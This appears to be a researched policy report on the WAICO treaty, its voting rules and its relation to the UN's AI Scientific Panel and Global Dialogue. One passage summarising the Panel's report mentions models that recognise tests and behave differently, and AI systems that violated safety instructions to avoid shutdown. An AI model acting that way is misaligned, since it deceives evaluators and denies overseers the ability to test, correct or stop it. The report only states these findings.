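# The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations' work on AI governance

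## The UN's AI bodies and the origin of WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty, the WAICO Agreement, on 16 July 2026. Ten days earlier, the United Nations opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Global Dialogue is an annual forum where all UN member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups, can discuss how to govern AI. It works alongside another new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts assess AI research for governments.

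The aims of WAICO and the UN bodies overlap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution in Washington, reports that Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation and that China's government has offered itself as a partner in helping other countries build AI capability at home. The Global Dialogue's mandate also includes helping developing countries build capacity. WAICO would complement the UN bodies if its work fed into theirs or if it did things they do not, but it would bypass them if it moved decisions, members or attention to another forum.

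Observers raised this question almost as soon as China made its proposal. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) noted that China had mentioned its planned organization in its statement on the UN resolution that created the two bodies. Rahimi-Midani wrote that it remained to be seen whether such initiatives would compete with the UN process or complement it.

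### From the Global Digital Compact to Resolution 79/325

The UN's AI bodies began with the Global Digital Compact, a framework on digital cooperation that member states adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states committed to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on its governance. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, had proposed both, along with a global fund to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The Compact left the details to later talks. The President of the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead them, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

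Those talks took up most of 2025, and the planned outcome of the Dialogue became more modest with each draft. The draft of 24 June provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The draft of 17 July replaced it with negotiations on a declaration, and the final text replaced those with consultations on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an account by a civil society project on digital policy, treats this last change as the most significant one from the previous draft. China announced its WAICO proposal on 26 July, between the 17 July draft and the final text, when the UN's plans were still open. CADE's account gives no sign that the proposal affected the UN text.

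The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025 as Resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies. The preamble limits the resolution, and everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, to "the non-military domain". The UN Secretariat must support both bodies within its existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

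### The Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead the work.

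The Panel synthesizes existing studies on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one annual report, and does no original research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what the evidence shows about a risk but does not recommend a law or treaty in response. The Panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

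The consensus of the previous August had broken down by the time the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but suspected that the expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. China's representative asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

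The members' terms run until 11 February 2029. China, Germany and the United States each have two nationals on the Panel, the most the rules allow. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, as the United Nations (2026) announced at the launch. Much of the report concerns what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they regulate, but AI develops so quickly that the evidence may arrive too late. The Panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Safety testing has not kept up. Companies largely design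 the tests for their own models, and some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

The report also documents how few countries shape AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and those in all other countries produced 13. Citing the UN's trade and development body, the Panel adds that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Panel argues that access to AI tools alone would not close this divide, because countries also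 need the infrastructure, skilled people and public institutions to influence how AI develops.

The Panel suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, capital, computing power, energy and talent, and WAICO would fill a real gap if it did this for its members. But the Panel also describes AI governance as fragmented, with contradictory national rules and no comparable standards for evaluating models, and another forum could add to that problem. The report calls the UN "the foremost global forum" for transboundary risks on this scale, but this is a premise the Panel starts from, so it is weak evidence that governance should stay at the UN.

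### The Global Dialogue and its first session

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days alongside a larger UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session includes speeches by senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report, and discussions of subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

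That summary is the session's main product, and it is not binding. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that it carries less political weight because states do not negotiate its wording. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions that WAICO could take over, but WAICO could still "bypass" it by drawing away ministers' attention or making governments less willing to seek agreement at the UN.

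Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Six months of consultations had brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is therefore where WAICO's offer comes closest to what governments asked of the UN.

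Attendance figures for the Dialogue vary. The UN's page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number of countries, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and cites a UN information page. The figure of 163 is the safest for comparing the Dialogue with WAICO because it counts national delegations and comes from the organizer. On that count, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

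López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing them takes investment and cooperation.
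- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives together.

The last of these comes closest to a UN position on bodies such as WAICO. The co-chairs called for more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" and described the UN as a convening platform. They did not claim that AI governance should happen only at the UN, so the mere existence of another organization does not conflict with their summary.

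The co-chairs' judgment of "convergence" looks generous on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their approach in human rights law. The blog considered universal access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it, the theme most likely to produce commitments. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

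### The UN calendar for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea as its co-chairs. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This makes their task harder than their predecessors' because, unlike the co-chairs' summary, common understandings require governments to agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal participation gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement more difficult.

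Any common understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's eighty-second session. The Center on International Cooperation dates the review to September 2027. The session does not open until September, so the resolution conflicts with Tanner and colleagues' statement that the review will coincide with the May meeting in New York.

Under resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" also use the review to consider and decide on the continuation of the two bodies' terms of reference. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw the Dialogue as more at risk than the Panel, since it had a mandate for only one more meeting while the Panel had three years. The resolution is less definite, because it provides for annual meetings but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. WAICO will be taking shape while the future of the UN bodies is still undecided.

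### WAICO from proposal to signing

- **26 July 2025:** Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same time.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. China referred to its own proposal in its statement on the resolution.
- **Later in 2025:** President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting.
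- **Summer 2026:** Chinese officials said that work to establish the organization was accelerating, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters.
- **16 July 2026:** Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO Agreement in Shanghai. A chair's statement from that year's conference backed the agreement the next day, as MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reported.

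## What the founding texts say about the relationship

The states that signed the WAICO Agreement set up an organization outside the UN system but made convergence with the UN's work on AI one of its functions. No full text of the treaty seems to be publicly available in English, Chinese or Russian. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, described its articles in detail in August 2026, but paraphrased most of the provisions and quoted only short phrases. Any argument that depends on a single word of the treaty therefore needs some caution.

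### An independent organization

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes it as operating outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be true, because the Charter's purposes are broad and an organization can pursue them without giving any UN body a say in its budget, staff or decisions. The General Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "within the United Nations" and can change or end their mandates by passing another resolution, but it has no such power over WAICO.

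Article 2 of the Agreement gives WAICO four purposes. It is to develop AI that is centred on people and available to all, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap in access to AI technologies and services, and address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 turns these into six functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among member states
- strengthening cooperation on capacity-building
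- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices
- cooperating on AI science and technology, including an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the process in the UN framework
- cooperating with other international organizations

Article 3 also restricts WAICO to civilian uses of AI, so the organization does not cover military AI, which Resolution 79/325 leaves out too.

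### The convergence clause

The fifth function is the Agreement's clearest link to the UN. It gives WAICO a mandate to align its work with the UN's. A member that disliked a WAICO proposal could cite this mandate to argue that the proposal contradicted something governments had agreed at the UN. The clause also makes it harder to argue that the founders designed WAICO purely as a rival to the UN.

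But the commitment is loose. The phrase Magliveras quotes, "process within the U.N. framework", does not name the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel or the Global Digital Compact. Convergence could also happen in either direction. WAICO could adjust its positions to match what the UN agrees, or its members could promote their own positions at the UN until the UN moved towards them.

None of the provisions that Magliveras describes requires WAICO to report to the General Assembly, submit its work to the Dialogue, use the Panel's findings or follow the "common understandings" that governments are due to negotiate in 2027. There is also no procedure for resolving a conflict between a WAICO decision and a UN one.

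China's early plans for the organization are more specific. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists three areas of future work. The third is to support a stronger role for the UN and to implement the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. This promise is more concrete because both UN bodies come from the Compact. But Sun and Zhou attribute the plans only to unnamed "relevant parties", and a statement of priorities does not bind WAICO as a treaty article would.

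The link is also one-sided, because Resolution 79/325 does not mention WAICO. The resolution encourages UN agencies and other UN bodies to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries build AI capacity. This does not apply to WAICO, which is outside the UN system.

### Where the mandates overlap

Set beside Resolution 79/325, the articles that Magliveras describes cover many of the same subjects, but they often give WAICO a different task.

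| Subject | WAICO Agreement | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Cooperation among members and a platform to match supply with demand | Discussion of capacity gaps, including high-performance computing; findings to inform the work of UN agencies |
| Interoperability of rules | Alignment of strategies, governance rules and technical standards | Discussion of compatibility; talks on common understandings in 2027 |
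| Open-source AI | Joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem | Discussion of open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safety | One of the four purposes, with no separate function | A subject for the Dialogue; the Panel assesses evidence on risks |
| Human rights | Not among the purposes or functions | A subject for the Dialogue |
| Scientific assessment | No dedicated body | The Panel's annual report |
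| Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval | Dialogue open to all UN members; 40 individual experts on the Panel |
| Non-state participants | Possible donors | Participants in the Dialogue |
| Decision-making | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote | No binding decisions |

The two mandates both cover capacity-building but conflict little. The Dialogue can discuss what developing countries lack, but the resolution leaves practical help to UN agencies, "within their respective mandates and resources". WAICO could provide such help itself. Sun and Zhou report that it will prioritise capacity-building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO complements the UN if it trains officials whom no UN agency would have trained, but whether it does so is less clear if governments send WAICO people and money that would otherwise have gone to a UN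 programme.

WAICO will also have its own budget, unlike the Panel and the Dialogue. Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council can adjust a country's contribution for its level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to members, non-members and other international organizations.

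The two mandates come closest to conflict over rules. The Dialogue discusses whether different countries' approaches are compatible, while WAICO is meant to align its members' rules and technical standards and build consensus among them. Its members could therefore settle a common position before the UN talks on common understandings. That might help the UN by leaving the co-chairs fewer positions to reconcile, but it might also produce a bloc that arrives in New York with little room to compromise. The convergence clause favours the first outcome but does not rule out the second.

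The texts differ more clearly on human rights. The Dialogue's mandate includes protecting and promoting human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI that complies with international law. Article 2 of the Agreement refers to people-centred, ethical and non-discriminatory development, but Magliveras reports no purpose or function that concerns human rights as such. The UN Charter provides an indirect route, because one of its purposes is to encourage respect for human rights. According to Sun and Zhou, the Agreement also contains a set of basic principles, which may add something on human rights. Still, a government that wanted to discuss surveillance or discrimination by AI systems would have a firmer basis at the UN.

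Both texts mention safety, but only the UN has a body, the Scientific Panel, whose regular work includes assessing AI's risks. Article 5 gives WAICO two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could later set up its own expert panel. For now, WAICO could use the Scientific Panel's reports instead of duplicating them.

Companies, researchers and civil society groups have a right to take part in the Dialogue's discussions. In WAICO, Magliveras describes companies and individuals only as donors. The Council must approve each contribution, which may not distort the organization's purposes or functions. As a safeguard for the UN bodies, Resolution 79/325 calls for voluntary contributions to be made public.

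### How few states could decide for WAICO

The Council makes WAICO's decisions. Article 7 sets its quorum at two-thirds of all members. Members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

If all 29 original signatories join, at least two-thirds of them, or 20 members, must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, or 14. Fourteen states, fewer than half of the members, could then adopt a position in WAICO's name.

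The Agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so WAICO could start with three members. The quorum would then be two, and if only two members attended and both voted, both would have to vote in favour.

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes and one vote, which are correct only if one of the members present abstains. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 19 vote, and two-thirds of 19 is 12.7, so 13 votes are enough. With two present and one abstaining, one vote is enough.

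| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at quorum if all vote | Votes needed at quorum if one abstains | Votes needed if all members attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

The lower figures also assume that an abstention does not count as a vote. Other treaties use this rule. For example, the founding agreement of the Global Green Growth Institute, an intergovernmental body based in Seoul, defines members "present and voting" as those who cast "an affirmative or a negative vote". Magliveras does not report a definition in the WAICO Agreement. If WAICO follows the same rule, a proposal could pass with even fewer than 13 votes. If ten of the 20 members abstained, seven votes would be enough.

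Opponents could still stop a decision. At a meeting of 20 where everyone votes, seven votes against are enough to block a proposal. Ten of the 29 members could also prevent a quorum by staying away. Small majorities are therefore most likely to matter when other members are indifferent or do not send anyone. This can happen at the UN too, as the vote on the Scientific Panel's members showed.

It is less clear what a decision would oblige members to do. Magliveras thinks WAICO may produce legally binding rules on AI, perhaps as principles and guidelines. Sun and Zhou report that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on countries' AI development or affect their cooperation with others. This suggests the founders do not expect WAICO to be a strict regulator, at least at first. Even a non-binding position could influence UN talks, however, if other governments took it to represent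 all of WAICO's members.

### Routes to a formal UN link

An organization outside the UN can establish a formal link with it in two main ways. The first is observer status in the General Assembly, which lets the organization attend meetings and speak but not vote. The Assembly grants this status by resolution to intergovernmental organizations whose work covers matters of interest to the Assembly. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic body with its secretariat in Beijing, has had observer status since 2004.

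The second is a relationship agreement, a treaty between the organization and the UN. A convention text published by the Organization of American States covers treaties "between international organizations". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is independent of the UN but has a relationship agreement with it. Such agreements can cover information exchange, attendance at each other's meetings and reporting. A relationship agreement could provide what the convergence clause lacks, and WAICO's function of cooperating with other international organizations would give it a basis for negotiating one.

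There is no public sign that WAICO has sought either link. Sun and Zhou report only that it will "explore" cooperation with the UN and other international and regional organizations. WAICO is still being set up, so the lack of an application is weak evidence about its intentions.

WAICO may not need formal status to contribute to the Dialogue, which is open to "all relevant stakeholders". Magliveras, who is critical of the UN's record on AI, asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the Dialogue if WAICO succeeded in producing binding rules, but the resolution already seems to allow it to take part. Magliveras also suggests that WAICO's work would be hard to ignore if the Scientific Panel had to draft a legal instrument. The General Assembly would first have to change the Panel's mandate, which rules out prescribing policy.

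### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The number of signatories has grown since July. The original 29 came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, which brought the total to 37. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, gave the number of founding members as 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

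China calls the signatories founding members, but to join, they must also ratify the Agreement or accept it in an equivalent way. Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force only after three states have done so. China was the first. The Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the Agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

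Russia followed on 18 November, when its government published a decree accepting the Agreement. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree, which instructs the foreign ministry to notify China's government. As of early December 2026, no third ratification is publicly known, so the Agreement does not appear to be in force.

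The low threshold lets WAICO start work soon, but it gives its first members unusual influence. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to fill in much that the Agreement leaves open, including the powers of its chairperson. The Council will also adopt the financial regulations, set members' contributions and approve applications to join. China, Russia and one other state could make these choices before most signatories have a vote if the Agreement takes effect with three members. Members that dislike the result can leave, but Article 17 requires at least a year's notice.

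Those first members will also decide how to use the convergence clause. The Agreement allows them to send WAICO's work to the Global Dialogue, or to settle their positions in Shanghai and give the UN little consideration.

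## What governments and UN officials have said and done

Chinese officials have called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance since the day China proposed WAICO, including after the signing of the WAICO Agreement. UN officials have welcomed WAICO but have not given it a role in the UN's work. The United States rejects global governance of AI in any forum. The European Union backs the UN bodies, and no EU member is a known signatory of the WAICO Agreement.

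### China's statements on the UN's role

China's position builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, described it as "a blueprint and direction for global AI governance". Chinese officials have made these main statements since then:

- **26 July 2025, Shanghai:** The Action Plan, published as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calls on governments to "take the U.N. as the main channel" and carry out the Global Digital Compact. It also supports the creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
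- **25 September 2025, New York:** At the UN meeting that launched the Global Dialogue, Ma again called the UN the "main channel". He hoped for "mutual reinforcement between WAICO and the Global Dialogue".
- **1 November 2025, Gyeongju, South Korea:** Xi proposed WAICO to the leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit as a source of "public goods on AI". The account in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes no remark by Xi on the UN's role.
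- **April 2026, Vienna:** Li Song, China's envoy to the UN there, repeated the "main channel" position, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).
- **May 2026:** China's UN ambassador supported the UN's "central role" and both of its AI bodies, as the text of Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, shows.
- **17 June 2026:** The Chinese government held a press conference on a white paper about global governance. Fudan University reports nothing from it on how WAICO would relate to the UN.
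- **6 July 2026, Geneva:** At the first Global Dialogue, Ambassador Jia Guide asked all parties to "uphold the role of the UN as the main channel". The summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) mentions the coming Shanghai conference but not WAICO.
- **17 July 2026, Shanghai:** Foreign Minister Wang Yi told UN Secretary-General António Guterres that one of WAICO's three purposes was to support the UN's "primary role" in AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). The chair's statement from that week's conference, published as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), refers to the UN's "central role" and supports both UN bodies.
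- **31 July 2026, New York:** Fu called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" for global AI governance at a briefing that China Daily (2026) covered. He said WAICO would complement and reinforce the UN's work.

Officials' wording did not change in any consistent way once WAICO existed. They used "main channel" and "central role" both before and after the signing. "Primary role" appears only after the signing, but this may be a translator's choice in the ministry's English account.

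These statements leave open which organization would write global rules for AI. In July 2025 Ma said China would use WAICO to "gradually form a broadly agreed global AI governance framework" and corresponding standards. Two months later, in New York, Ma endorsed the UN as the main channel and immediately afterward described almost the same goal, but did not assign that goal to WAICO. For technical standards, the Action Plan backs existing organizations such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. China could therefore keep calling the UN the main channel while developing its preferred rules through WAICO in Shanghai.

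Xi's reported remarks put less emphasis on the UN than his diplomats' statements do. At the launch he called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a way to unite countries in advancing AI development and governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is a larger ambition than filling gaps in the UN's work. But short news reports omit much of a speech, so the lack of UN language in them is weak evidence of a different policy.

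### The source of "useful supplement"

News reports have quoted China as calling WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN. The earliest traceable source is a speech by Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms the date.

The ministry's English text is worded differently, with Ma promising to "complement the efforts of the U.N. and its relevant specialized agencies". Five days after the speech, China Daily's *每日一词* column (2025) printed a closely matching Chinese passage that uses the phrase 有益补充, literally "useful supplement". The two English versions therefore probably translate the same Chinese phrase.

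The technology news site Pandaily used the phrase "useful supplement" in English on 28 July, in *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), two days before the ministry posted its own translation. Pandaily also extended the claim to "other current mechanisms", which Ma's text does not mention. An earlier English report, Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), omitted the line.

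### China's work on AI capacity at the UN

China was already working on AI capacity-building through the UN when it proposed WAICO. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which China sponsored. That September, China published its own capacity-building plan. Ma said WAICO would help carry out both. If it does, it would clearly complement the UN, because a body outside the UN would be putting an Assembly resolution into practice.

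China also leads a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building with Zambia, an informal group of UN member states that work together on the subject. Fu reported in May 2026 that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China over about two years. The workshops brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states, or about one for each country in the UN.

UN officials have taken part in some of this work. Fu announced that the Group and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs would host a workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific region in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Fudan University reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, spoke at a Group event attended by more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organizations.

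China's offers in Geneva and Shanghai were broader but less specific. In Geneva, Jia described China as a "pioneer in AI capacity building", but the ministry's summary gives no budget or number of training places. In Shanghai, Chinese institutions released several cooperation initiatives. According to Fudan University, these cover compatible standards, the exchange of safety practices, and scientific support for developing countries. Tanner and colleagues also report an action plan from China's economic planning agency that covers eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems.

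Some developing countries consider these offers important. At the briefing on 31 July, Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said that a lack of computing power was the main constraint for most African countries. He called the commitments made in Shanghai on computing and standards "of real consequence". China Daily reports that other speakers asked for practical support to follow the initiatives.

WAICO could add a permanent staff and budget to work that China now does partly through an informal group, the Group of Friends. WAICO's effect on the UN will depend partly on whether it hosts workshops with UN departments, as the Group of Friends has planned to do.

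### Who signed and who stayed out

Most signatories are in Asia and Africa. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the original 29, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Six of the eight countries that signed at the end of July are also Asian or African.

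The known signatories include no member of the EU or the G7, a group of large advanced economies. China's invitation was open to every country, so these governments could have signed. They may object to WAICO, see little benefit in it, or still be deciding.

Some signatories of the WAICO Agreement also take part in other international work on AI. Kazakhstan signed three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that Kazakhstan and Togo, another WAICO signatory, also belong to the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU's chief helped launch in July 2026. This overlap makes it less likely that signatories see WAICO as a replacement for the UN.

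Governments that support WAICO do not all want the same thing from it. Pakistan's UN ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, called it a platform for countries to strengthen their national capacities, which is close to the role Ma described. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, described a larger role, saying in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of global AI, according to Xinhua. An organization with that much influence could compete with the Global Dialogue for ministers' attention, even if its members never intended it to.

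### What Guterres said in Shanghai

Guterres attended the signing ceremony on 16 July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). He spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference the next day and mentioned WAICO once. He praised China's 2023 Initiative as a strong message of commitment and leadership, and added that "WAICO is its natural development" (Guterres, *Secretary-General*, 2026).

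Turning to the UN's own work, he said that every nation needed a seat at the table and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". He described WAICO as the continuation of a Chinese policy and the Dialogue as the place where all countries could take part. He thus welcomed WAICO without weakening the UN's claim to be the universal forum.

Guterres also asked for support for two UN projects that overlap with WAICO's planned work. The first is a network of centres for AI capacity-building, for which more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres. China's nomination is a small but concrete sign that it is willing to work through the UN while it builds WAICO. The second project is a Global Fund for AI, on which he promised recommendations soon.

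On safety, Guterres called for common approaches to testing and risk assessment and for governance "anchored in international law". He also said human rights must be protected. The chair's statement from the same conference lists WAICO's fundamental principles, including respect for the UN Charter, national sovereignty, equality and the diversity of civilizations. Human rights are not on the list, so the principles do little to address the gap on human rights in the Agreement's purposes and functions.

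News coverage of the speech was selective. Xinhua quoted "natural development" and the line about a seat at the table but left out the next sentence, about the Global Dialogue. UN News' *Guterres* described the UN's bodies and projects but did not mention WAICO. Someone who read only one of these reports would get a lopsided view of what he had endorsed.

The strongest reported endorsement comes from Guterres's meeting with Wang that day. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he "spoke highly" of the initiative to establish WAICO and said the UN was ready to "support the WAICO in playing an important role". The conversation was private, and the speech the UN published contains no such promise.

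That promise, even if reported accurately, would not give WAICO a UN mandate. Guterres can attend a ceremony, praise an organization and tell UN staff to cooperate with it, but only the General Assembly can make WAICO an observer. His envoy, Gill, was more cautious two weeks later at the briefing in New York, where he said that AI initiatives should complement one another and that "the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

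Guterres is also about to leave office after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his departure comes at a critical time for AI governance. His successor will deal with WAICO once it starts work and may see it differently.

### The United States, the European Union and India

American officials object to global governance of AI, regardless of who runs it. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a UN meeting that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, Axios (2025) reported. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he repeated this position at an AI summit in New Delhi.

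Kratsios took the same position at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports his argument that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to constrain it with a new global structure.

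The United States still takes part in some international work on AI. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak about AI adoption and economic growth at the first Global Dialogue. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

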